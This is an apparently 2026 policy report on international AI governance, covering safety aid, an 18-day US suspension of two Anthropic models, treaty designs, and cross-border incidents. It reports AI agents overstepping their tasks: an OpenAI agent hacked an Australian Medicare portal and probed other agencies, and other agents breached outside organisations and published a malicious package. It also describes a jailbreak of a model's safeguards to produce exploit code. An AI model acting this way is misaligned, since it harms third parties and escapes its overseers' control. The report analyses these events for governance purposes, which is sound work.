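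The table separates assistance with using AI from assistance with making it safe. It shows roughly how much emphasis each receives and is not an audit of spending.

| Programme | Main purpose | Safety content | Simplest measure of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO readiness assessments | Find gaps in a country's AI policies | One of five subject areas is law and regulation | Assessments completed |
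| ITU training and summits | Teach skills and exchange experience | Some | People trained |
| World Bank loans and advice | Build connections, computing power, data and skills | Small, unless a project supports a regulator | Projects financed |
| American finance programmes and Tech Prosperity Corps | Help partners buy and use American AI | Incidental | Sales financed, volunteers sent |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Share safety work in Southeast Asia | Most of it | Meetings and joint projects |
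| World AI Cooperation Organization | Share AI technology and cooperate on governance | Mixed | Members and projects |

None of the measures in the last column is a safety outcome. The UNESCO assessments come closest to giving an estimate of the safety share. They examine five subjects: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. Counting only law gives a safety share of about a fifth, but this is a share of the subjects covered, not of the money spent, and some of the laws deal with matters other than safety. Repeating an assessment after a few years would at least show whether a country had filled the gaps found the first time, as Nigeria's two health evaluations did, but it would be hard to tell how much of the change was due to UNESCO.

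Guterres has proposed a Global Fund to address the shortage of money, though the Bridgetown declaration named no donors. If the fund met its $3 billion target and split the money equally among the 118 countries outside the major AI governance initiatives, each would receive about $25 million. If a tenth of that went to safety, each country would have about $2.5 million, perhaps enough to pay a small team for several years.

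That calculation is only an illustration, because the safety share depends on what donors and recipients choose. Recipients may well prefer data centres and training courses that help their economies. The Montreal Protocol's fund avoided this problem because it paid only the costs of complying with the treaty. Without a safety standard, an AI fund would have no obvious way to separate safety costs from other costs.

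Regional cooperation could make a small budget go further. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in 2025 to create an AI Safety Network, with Malaysia as the main sponsor. Singapore belongs to both ASEAN and NAAIMES, so it could teach other ASEAN members the methods it has already developed. For example, the second joint test included Malay, which is far more widely spoken in Malaysia than in Singapore.

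China offers poorer countries another source of help. It sponsored a resolution on AI capacity-building that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. A year later it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and launched it in July 2026. China presents the organisation as a way to stop a few countries and companies from keeping the benefits of AI to themselves.

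This offer may appeal to governments that want the technology soon and distrust American suppliers. Its effect on safety will depend on whether recipients learn to test what they receive, including Chinese models. The organisation and ASEAN's network are both too new to have shown that any danger has fallen.

### Eighteen days without Anthropic's newest models

Many countries rely on AI models that foreign companies run on servers abroad. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and applied both in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

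Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only about 50 organisations could use it, mainly to find weaknesses in software before attackers did, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The order therefore also took a tool away from people trying to protect computer systems.

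The government acted after hearing about the Amazon researchers' way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. The models it tried included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model that the order did not affect.

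Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem. But the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so foreign users had no official evidence to compare with the company's account. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

The government restored access in stages, starting in the United States. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes these organisations as major American companies and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when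 its international partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless requests. The order therefore led to a change in the product, which cannot be shown for any of the joint tests. It is doubtful that this change made anyone much safer if other models could already do the same things.

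The ban did limited practical damage abroad because Anthropic's older models kept working and other companies sold similar ones. A longer ban covering several suppliers would be much more serious. Such a ban is plausible because the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The suspension was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its release, but the order made no exception for Britain or any other ally. A government that had built its safety programme around access to such a model would have lost that access in one evening.

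The same order shows how much power the supplier's home government has. If Fable 5 had been dangerous, the US government could have protected people in every country by switching it off. No recipient government could have done that, however well trained its experts were.

In return for a more predictable relationship, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. It said this cooperation might offer the beginnings of a model for global coordination. But it made these promises only to the US government, so foreign institutes would still have to rely on invitations.

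Other governments responded by looking for ways to depend less on American suppliers. A British minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that Britain should develop technologies "that no one else can do without". Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicted that the European Commission would see the episode as vindicating its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The proposal, published shortly before the suspension, aims to stop foreign states from deciding whether the EU has access to strategically important AI.

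Downloadable models would make recipients less dependent on foreign suppliers, since a supplier cannot switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computers. But the supplier also cannot recall that copy or force its owner to install better safeguards, so a country that moves to such models for sovereignty needs more testing skill of its own.

The United States could promise foreign institutes advance warning of a suspension, or continued access for testing, in a treaty or an aid agreement. A treaty would make the promise more binding, though governments usually insist on exceptions for national security. Anthropic could not have guaranteed this by itself, because it had to obey the order.

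British access became less certain again in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 first to vetted American organisations and did not let AISI test it beforehand, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a report on the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it, and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI gave AISI early access to its Astra model that month. AISI is one of the world's leading testers of advanced models, so a lack of skill does not explain why it could test OpenAI's model but not Anthropic's.

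## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents crossed borders

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally opened non-public files on an Australian government website. Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed at the time. Australia is rich, has its own AI safety institute and took part in the international network's joint tests, so it is a good test case for whether a capable national programme can protect a country from AI built elsewhere.

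### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after OpenAI asked it to research public spending on medicine. Researchers use the portal to look up aggregate figures, and it held no individual medical records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The incident may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

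Nobody is known to have suffered direct harm. The agent accessed aggregate statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but said that a similar incident elsewhere in government could be more serious.

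The agent had also visited the websites of three other public bodies. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said these visits appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But documents released in November showed that the agent had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) summarised the same documents, which show who knew about the breach and when. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June (18 June in the United States).

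| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
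| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The company attributed the delay between discovering the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). OpenAI had already recorded the breach by then, though that doesn't show that Altman knew about it.

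Existing Australian law fit the incident poorly. Federal criminal law forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, even from abroad, but the offence requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI said it had not intended some of the things its models did. Australia's law on reporting data breaches concerns personal information, and the agent apparently did not open any.

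HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law, but no court has considered the question. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also acknowledged to parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents (Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*).

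### The government's review

Albanese's department led a rapid review with the cybersecurity agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. It did not publish the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

Most of what the public knows about the findings therefore comes from ministers. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections" and that its cyber agencies were among the best in the world (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). He had an obvious reason to reassure people. The agencies had not detected the breach, though they may well be excellent. The portal was an old system, and the responsible minister then asked officials to move its data elsewhere.

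The recommendations are cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time, including when a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Another is that departments consider a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. The offence could make it easier to prosecute a company that never intended the harm.

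Ministers went further on the same day and announced plans for a law with a new regulator and "significant penalties". To operate in Australia, frontier developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, give independent evaluators access, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not yet defined a frontier developer, a reportable incident or "rapidly". The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

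### What more expertise in Canberra would have changed

More skilled staff could have made the portal harder to enter and the response faster. An earlier audit had found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial, and the agency agreed to ten recommendations from the national audit office, ANAO. A better-prepared agency might have noticed the intrusion in June and might have taken less than nine days to tell the prime minister's office about the email.

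In May 2026, weeks before the agent entered an old portal, the government had already warned agencies that frontier AI increased the risks from old systems and known weaknesses (Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*). The advice also said that agencies did not need the most advanced AI models to protect themselves, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

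Foreign advisers could hardly have given better advice, but they could have helped agencies act on it. The government has since ordered a stocktake of its systems by March 2027 (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). For a country with few cybersecurity staff, help with this kind of work would probably be more useful than training in testing frontier models.

Voluntary warnings can also work well. In October, security researchers outside Australia used AI to find critical weaknesses in a popular programming language, and the Australian government took several websites down and urgently patched them.

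Australian expertise would not have stopped OpenAI from running the agent, which Information Age describes as an internal agent without the safeguards usual in public models. Australia had no legal right to demand access to the agent, so its institute could have tested it before the breach only if OpenAI had offered access. Australia could improve its own defences, but only OpenAI could supervise the agent while it worked.

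### What a duty to notify would have changed

Under a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, Canberra would have known by 15 August at the latest, at least 26 days before the email. The duty would not have prevented the breach or shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident.

Those 26 days could have mattered a great deal, because OpenAI knew of a weakness in the portal and the portal's owner did not. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and that AI had cut this to about ten hours. Even if his figures are only roughly right, 26 days gives other attackers plenty of time to find the same weakness.

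Developers also have an incentive not to report breaches, because reporting brings bad publicity and possibly a lawsuit, and an unreported breach may never be discovered. OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident during a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A company that searches less thoroughly will find less to report, so a duty to report without a duty to monitor could give developers a reason not to look.

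Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes how the parliamentary committee on AI tried to deal with this in its final report. Under its proposal, regulators could not use information from a company's compulsory report to penalise it, but they could investigate independently and penalise it on other evidence. The committee also wants evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", which would make the government less dependent on what a company chooses to look for.

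Such evaluators would have to be skilled enough to recognise a serious incident. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find them.

### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google

The July attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, led indirectly to the discovery of the Medicare breach in Australia. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then began the wider review that uncovered the Medicare breach. By late September, it had also disclosed six other cases of agents misbehaving.

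Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during faulty tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public disclosure came at least three months after the earliest test, although a company may warn its victims before it tells the public.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The incident was already public when Australia made its announcement in September.

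The Australian government is the clearest example of a foreign victim in these cases. But chance can determine which country is affected. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Programmers worldwide use such libraries, so an AI developer may not know at first which governments to warn.

### European and American state law

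The EU has gone furthest in binding foreign developers through its own law. Its AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. These companies' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission has begun with requests for information, a modest first step because the companies write the answers, but it can fine a company whose answers are incorrect or misleading.

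The EU AI Act would probably not have helped Australia much in June. It requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to EU authorities, but not to governments outside the EU. Reading aggregate statistics may not count as a serious incident. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this exemption applies to an internal agent researching a question on the open internet.

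California's frontier AI law has applied since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the state, so its power over them doesn't depend on the threat of losing customers. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare breach probably fell outside it. The office doesn't have to share reports with foreign governments.

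California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions of dollars in sales. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Neither law is secure, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

Britain has no comparable law. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee said that the country's AI Security Institute still depended on voluntary cooperation (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The committee wants a separate regulator with power to pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. It also wants an international convention, so it does not think British law is enough.

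### Which countries can make developers comply

A foreign developer has a commercial reason to accept a country's rules if leaving would cost it more than complying. For example, a country can impose rules that cost $50 million a year on a developer that earns $500 million a year there, but not on one that earns only $5 million.

The EU, with about 450 million people, is clearly a large enough market to impose most rules. The United States and China also have very large markets, and can directly regulate developers based in their territory. Countries such as Japan, India and Britain could probably impose moderate rules, especially if these resembled European ones. A small country's best option may be to ask for something the developer already produces, such as a copy of the incident report it sends to Brussels. Providing this would cost the company almost nothing, so even a small market might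 be enough to get it.

Australia has only about 27 million people, but it has land and renewable energy for data centres. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI is involved in building a very large one outside Sydney. The parliamentary committee suggested requiring companies that want to train models in Australia to give the country's security agencies early access to them. But Australia also wants the investment, and HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* warned that threatening AI executives with prison could discourage companies from building there.

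Even a large market gives a government only limited protection against AI agents. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale in Australia. The proposed law could still reach OpenAI, because the company does business there, but a developer with no Australian customers or data centres would have much less to lose, and its agents could visit the same public websites.

The committee suggests that models trained abroad could meet Australian requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. A voluntary network would then help enforce one member's binding law. Australia might not have to send its own evaluators to California, but the arrangement would work only if the other institutes agreed to help and had enough access to the models.

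### Whether a treaty would have helped

These incidents are weaker evidence for an international treaty than they may seem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States, which has plenty of money and experts. A treaty would have bound the American government, which would still have had to supervise the companies, and an agent can misbehave even under strict rules.

Voluntary work also uncovered a good deal. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through its own review. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face attack alongside OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Harsh penalties might have made the companies less open. Australia, without negotiating with anyone, announced binding rules less than seven weeks after the public learned of the Medicare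 breach.

This is persuasive about preventing the incidents, but much less so about notification. Warning Services Australia promptly would have burdened OpenAI very little, yet the company took at least 29 days. A treaty could require the developer's home government to collect such reports and pass them to the affected country. States accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents in September 1986, only five months after Chernobyl. Such a duty would not guarantee prompt notification, as China's late reply to the WHO in January 2020 showed, but it would have let Australia hold the American government responsible as well as OpenAI.

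The *Terms of Reference* for the Australian prime minister's department's rapid review refer to Australia's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting". The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September is between those two governments, so it would not by itself give Australia a right to a warning. Countries with smaller markets have even less chance than Australia of securing that right on their own.

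## Sovereignty objections to binding AI rules and the proposals that answer them

Australia can ask for a right to be warned promptly about AI incidents, but the United States would have to grant it, because most frontier developers are American. Rules on frontier AI would also need China's consent to cover Chinese companies. Both governments appeal to sovereignty when discussing such rules, but they mean different things by it. Many poorer countries worry that others will write the rules and use them to keep the technology to themselves.

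### The American objection

Kratsios told a UN debate in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reported. Participants at AI Safety Connect, an event held the same week, discussed "red lines" that AI should not cross. They included people from the Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean safety institutes, but no American official spoke.

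Trump took the same position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said he would not permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful oversight.

These statements combine a sovereignty objection, that international bodies have no business controlling AI, with a policy objection, that strict rules would stifle a valuable technology. The policy objection would apply equally to a law passed by Congress. It seems to matter more, because the American government works closely with other states, and restricts its own companies, when it supports the purpose.

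On 15 November, for example, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA (2026), it sets up a shared security framework for AI supply chains. The signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that AI depends on. Protecting AI technology from outsiders overlaps somewhat with making models safe, because stolen models can be dangerous, but the two are different.

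Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). If he carries out the ban, it would severely restrict private business and undercut Kratsios's offer to help partner countries acquire their own AI infrastructure.

One serious worry for the United States about international control is that, if every state had one vote in a global AI body, other countries could vote to slow American developers while a rival continued in secret. A treaty could address this by requiring American consent to every change and providing for inspections in all the countries concerned. But other countries are unlikely to accept inspections if the United States refuses them.

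### China's support for the UN

China wants the UN to lead on AI governance but also wants each country to keep wide discretion over its own rules. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions at the UN about an international AI institution. It called on suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they provide AI, and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. In July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

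China is more open to international rules than the United States, but it has had to give up little for that position so far. No UN body can inspect a Chinese laboratory, and Chinese law already gives Beijing strong control over its companies. A UN proposal to let foreign evaluators examine Chinese models before release would be a real test of China's position.

It also serves Chinese interests. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Such groupings tend to limit China's access to advanced chips. Meanwhile, China has been gathering its own partners. Twenty-eight joined it at a conference in Shanghai in July, mostly from the Global South (Asia Times (2026)). Many of these countries may value Chinese technology more than Chinese views on governance.

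### Fear of rules written by others

Renata Dwan, now at the UN Foundation, helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. In Goldberg's interview with her, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, she recalled that developing countries resisted the language on AI safety. They asked whether richer countries were using safety "as a way to prevent access", and suspected they were being offered another version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They wanted to talk about development and capacity instead.

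Dwan thinks this is changing, and that governments increasingly agree on the need to discuss safety and risk. These countries had resisted mainly because they feared losing access, so they might accept a binding rule that guaranteed access more readily than a voluntary one that did not.

Recent American policy gives them reason for concern. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. It is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The Commerce Department issued the rule one day after the State Department announced that Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration.

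This did not require any of the five countries to sign a treaty, so refusing international rules gives a country little protection from outside control if its chips come from abroad.

### Critics who doubt the danger or the rule-makers

Some critics oppose an AI treaty no matter who writes it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from accidents and attacks. They oppose limits on who can build powerful models, because such limits are hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few hands.

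This is a good argument for assistance, since repairing old government systems is useful however fast AI improves. The 2026 incidents caused little known harm, so they do not refute it. But they showed that agents can break into real organisations before a model is on sale, so slow adoption by customers gives less protection than assumed in the argument. Resilience also depends on warnings, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn Australia.

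Rule-makers may also know too little to write good rules. Treaty proposals often define dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold may soon become out of date. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ operations today and better methods halve that number every year. Five years later, developers could train an equally capable model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European threshold.

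A treaty can keep up with the technology by leaving its threshold to a body that revises it regularly, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits without negotiating a new treaty. But governments would then have to accept duties they cannot fully foresee, which strengthens the sovereignty objection. A fixed threshold would let them know in advance what they had agreed to, but it would fall behind the technology.

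### How the objections shaped three texts

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. Under the resolution, governments can use the dialogue to discuss safe AI, human rights, capacity shortages and whether national rules are compatible. The dialogue meets once a year, and its chairs write a summary. It cannot adopt binding rules or examine a country's record, and the resolution excludes military AI. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but cannot prescribe it.

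These limits brought in cautious governments and allowed all members to accept the resolution without a vote. But they did not keep the support of the United States, which has the most frontier developers. Speaking at the UN a month later, Kratsios rejected global governance, and in February 2026 the United States voted against the list of experts for the panel. The General Assembly approved the list anyway.

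The Council of Europe's convention is binding, but it has large exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that the activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even a strict reading might therefore not cover a case like the Medicare breach, which involved an internal agent and apparently no personal records.

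Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or deal with the risks in other ways. The United States, which took part in the negotiations without being a member of the organisation, pressed for this flexibility and signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden. An exemption that helps persuade a country to sign does little for safety if the country then doesn't have to change anything.

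The third text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

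Unlike the other two texts, the accord covers the companies whose behaviour matters most. A competent outside auditor might catch a problem that a foreign safety institute would never be allowed to look for. But the companies made their promises to their own government, and other countries gained no right to see an auditor's findings.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI around Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) called them the two countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024. The table compares what each side said about the results of the September and November summits.

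| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Position in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | China will keep talking and respects the American choice of words | Further talks planned around the Shenzhen summit |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Not yet operating in the middle of the month |
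| Guardrails | Trump and Xi will create "joint guardrails" | Both leaders called for cooperation | No details announced |
| Humans in military decisions | Trump and Xi agreed that humans must be involved | Xi said AI should always be under human control | Not in any written statement |

The incident channel is the firmest result because both governments confirmed it, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. In a fact sheet, the White House promised another exchange of views by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed a way to notify each other of serious incidents, but in mid-November the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. That may work in an emergency if the officials know each other and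 can be reached. It is less reliable when an incident begins in a company and nobody has decided who must report it.

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides would also discuss how to share methods for testing advanced models, according to VOA. Such sharing would be assistance between rivals, which is useful mainly if both already want restraint and are held back only by distrust.

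The White House said the United States and China had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the wording the Americans had adopted, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Trump gave inconsistent accounts of what China wanted. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). After it, he said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead.

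The November results are harder to assess. China's foreign ministry reported that Xi called for coordination to prevent AI risks and that Trump called for cooperation, but it described no agreed safety mechanism. The White House had not published an account of the meeting when CNA analysed the summit. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU noted that nobody had explained what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

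Bessent announced the military agreement the same day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second version is much narrower. If a general orders an attack and a drone then chooses its own targets, the attack satisfies the second version but perhaps not the first. Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to either version.

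Trump promised guardrails one day after rejecting "globalist" regulation. The two statements are compatible because he objects to rules made by many countries but appears willing to consider limits he negotiates with one equal. Such limits could cover most of the world's frontier developers, but Australia, Barbados and every other country would depend on an agreement they had no part in making.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thought safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said China saw infighting in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

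### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine binding duties with national control. The table shows how four of them divide the work.

| Design | Who must comply | Who checks | What participants receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of national regulators | States, which regulate their own companies | An international body that examines the regulators | Trade in chips and AI products with other certified states |
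| International agency | States with frontier developers | The agency's evaluators | Access to AI for peaceful purposes, if the agency copies the nuclear bargain |
| Conditional treaty | Developers of models above a computing threshold, in states that join | A network of AI safety institutes | Incentives to join, which governments would have to negotiate |
| Conditional market access | Companies that sell in the participating countries | Independent auditors | Shared testing facilities and research |

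Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a certification system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Governments would first agree on minimum standards, and each would write its own law and supervise its own companies. An international organisation would check whether each national regulator met the standards, but would not license companies itself. Certified states would ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states specialised chips.

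The proposal draws on rules for shipping, aviation and money laundering. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether foreign regulators supervise their airlines properly. In January 2014 it downgraded India, which barred Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India recruited more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. India had the means to hire inspectors earlier, so the pressure of the downgrade probably mattered more than advice.

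Certification deals well with the complaint that foreigners would control domestic companies, because a country's own officials do the regulating. But like Wagman's pact, it relies on a threat that other countries could hardly carry out against the United States and China. Import bans would also be hard to enforce, since almost any product may soon involve some AI, and customs officers can't tell whether a shirt was designed with an uncertified model.

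Supporters could reply that the bans need to cover only the most advanced models and chips, which come from a few companies. That makes the system practical, but the United States and China would still have to want it. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

### An agency with limited inspections

Norway and Finland want an agency modelled partly on the IAEA, and Stauffacher would give binding rules a narrow scope so that most AI policy stayed national. Both ideas limit the intrusion on sovereignty, but an AI agency would have to inspect the most powerful states first, and the nuclear system does the opposite. Its full inspections are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their sites, if any, to open.

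The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent, because the United States and Russia both let international inspectors watch them destroy their stockpiles. It also protects secrets by allowing the host of a surprise inspection to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Inspectors may still learn what they need from samples at a chemical plant, but they could do very little at an AI laboratory without access to the computers.

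The strongest objection to an AI agency is that useful inspections would expose commercial and military secrets. If a careless inspector let someone steal a model's weights, the theft could create the danger that the agency was meant to prevent.

Martin and Kelly (2026) offer a partial reply in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. An auditor who checks a process needs less access than one who tries to understand the whole model. For example, a developer could have to record every large training run, complete certain tests before giving an agent internet access, and keep the results. Auditors could compare these records with the number of chips in the building and the electricity they used, without copying the weights.

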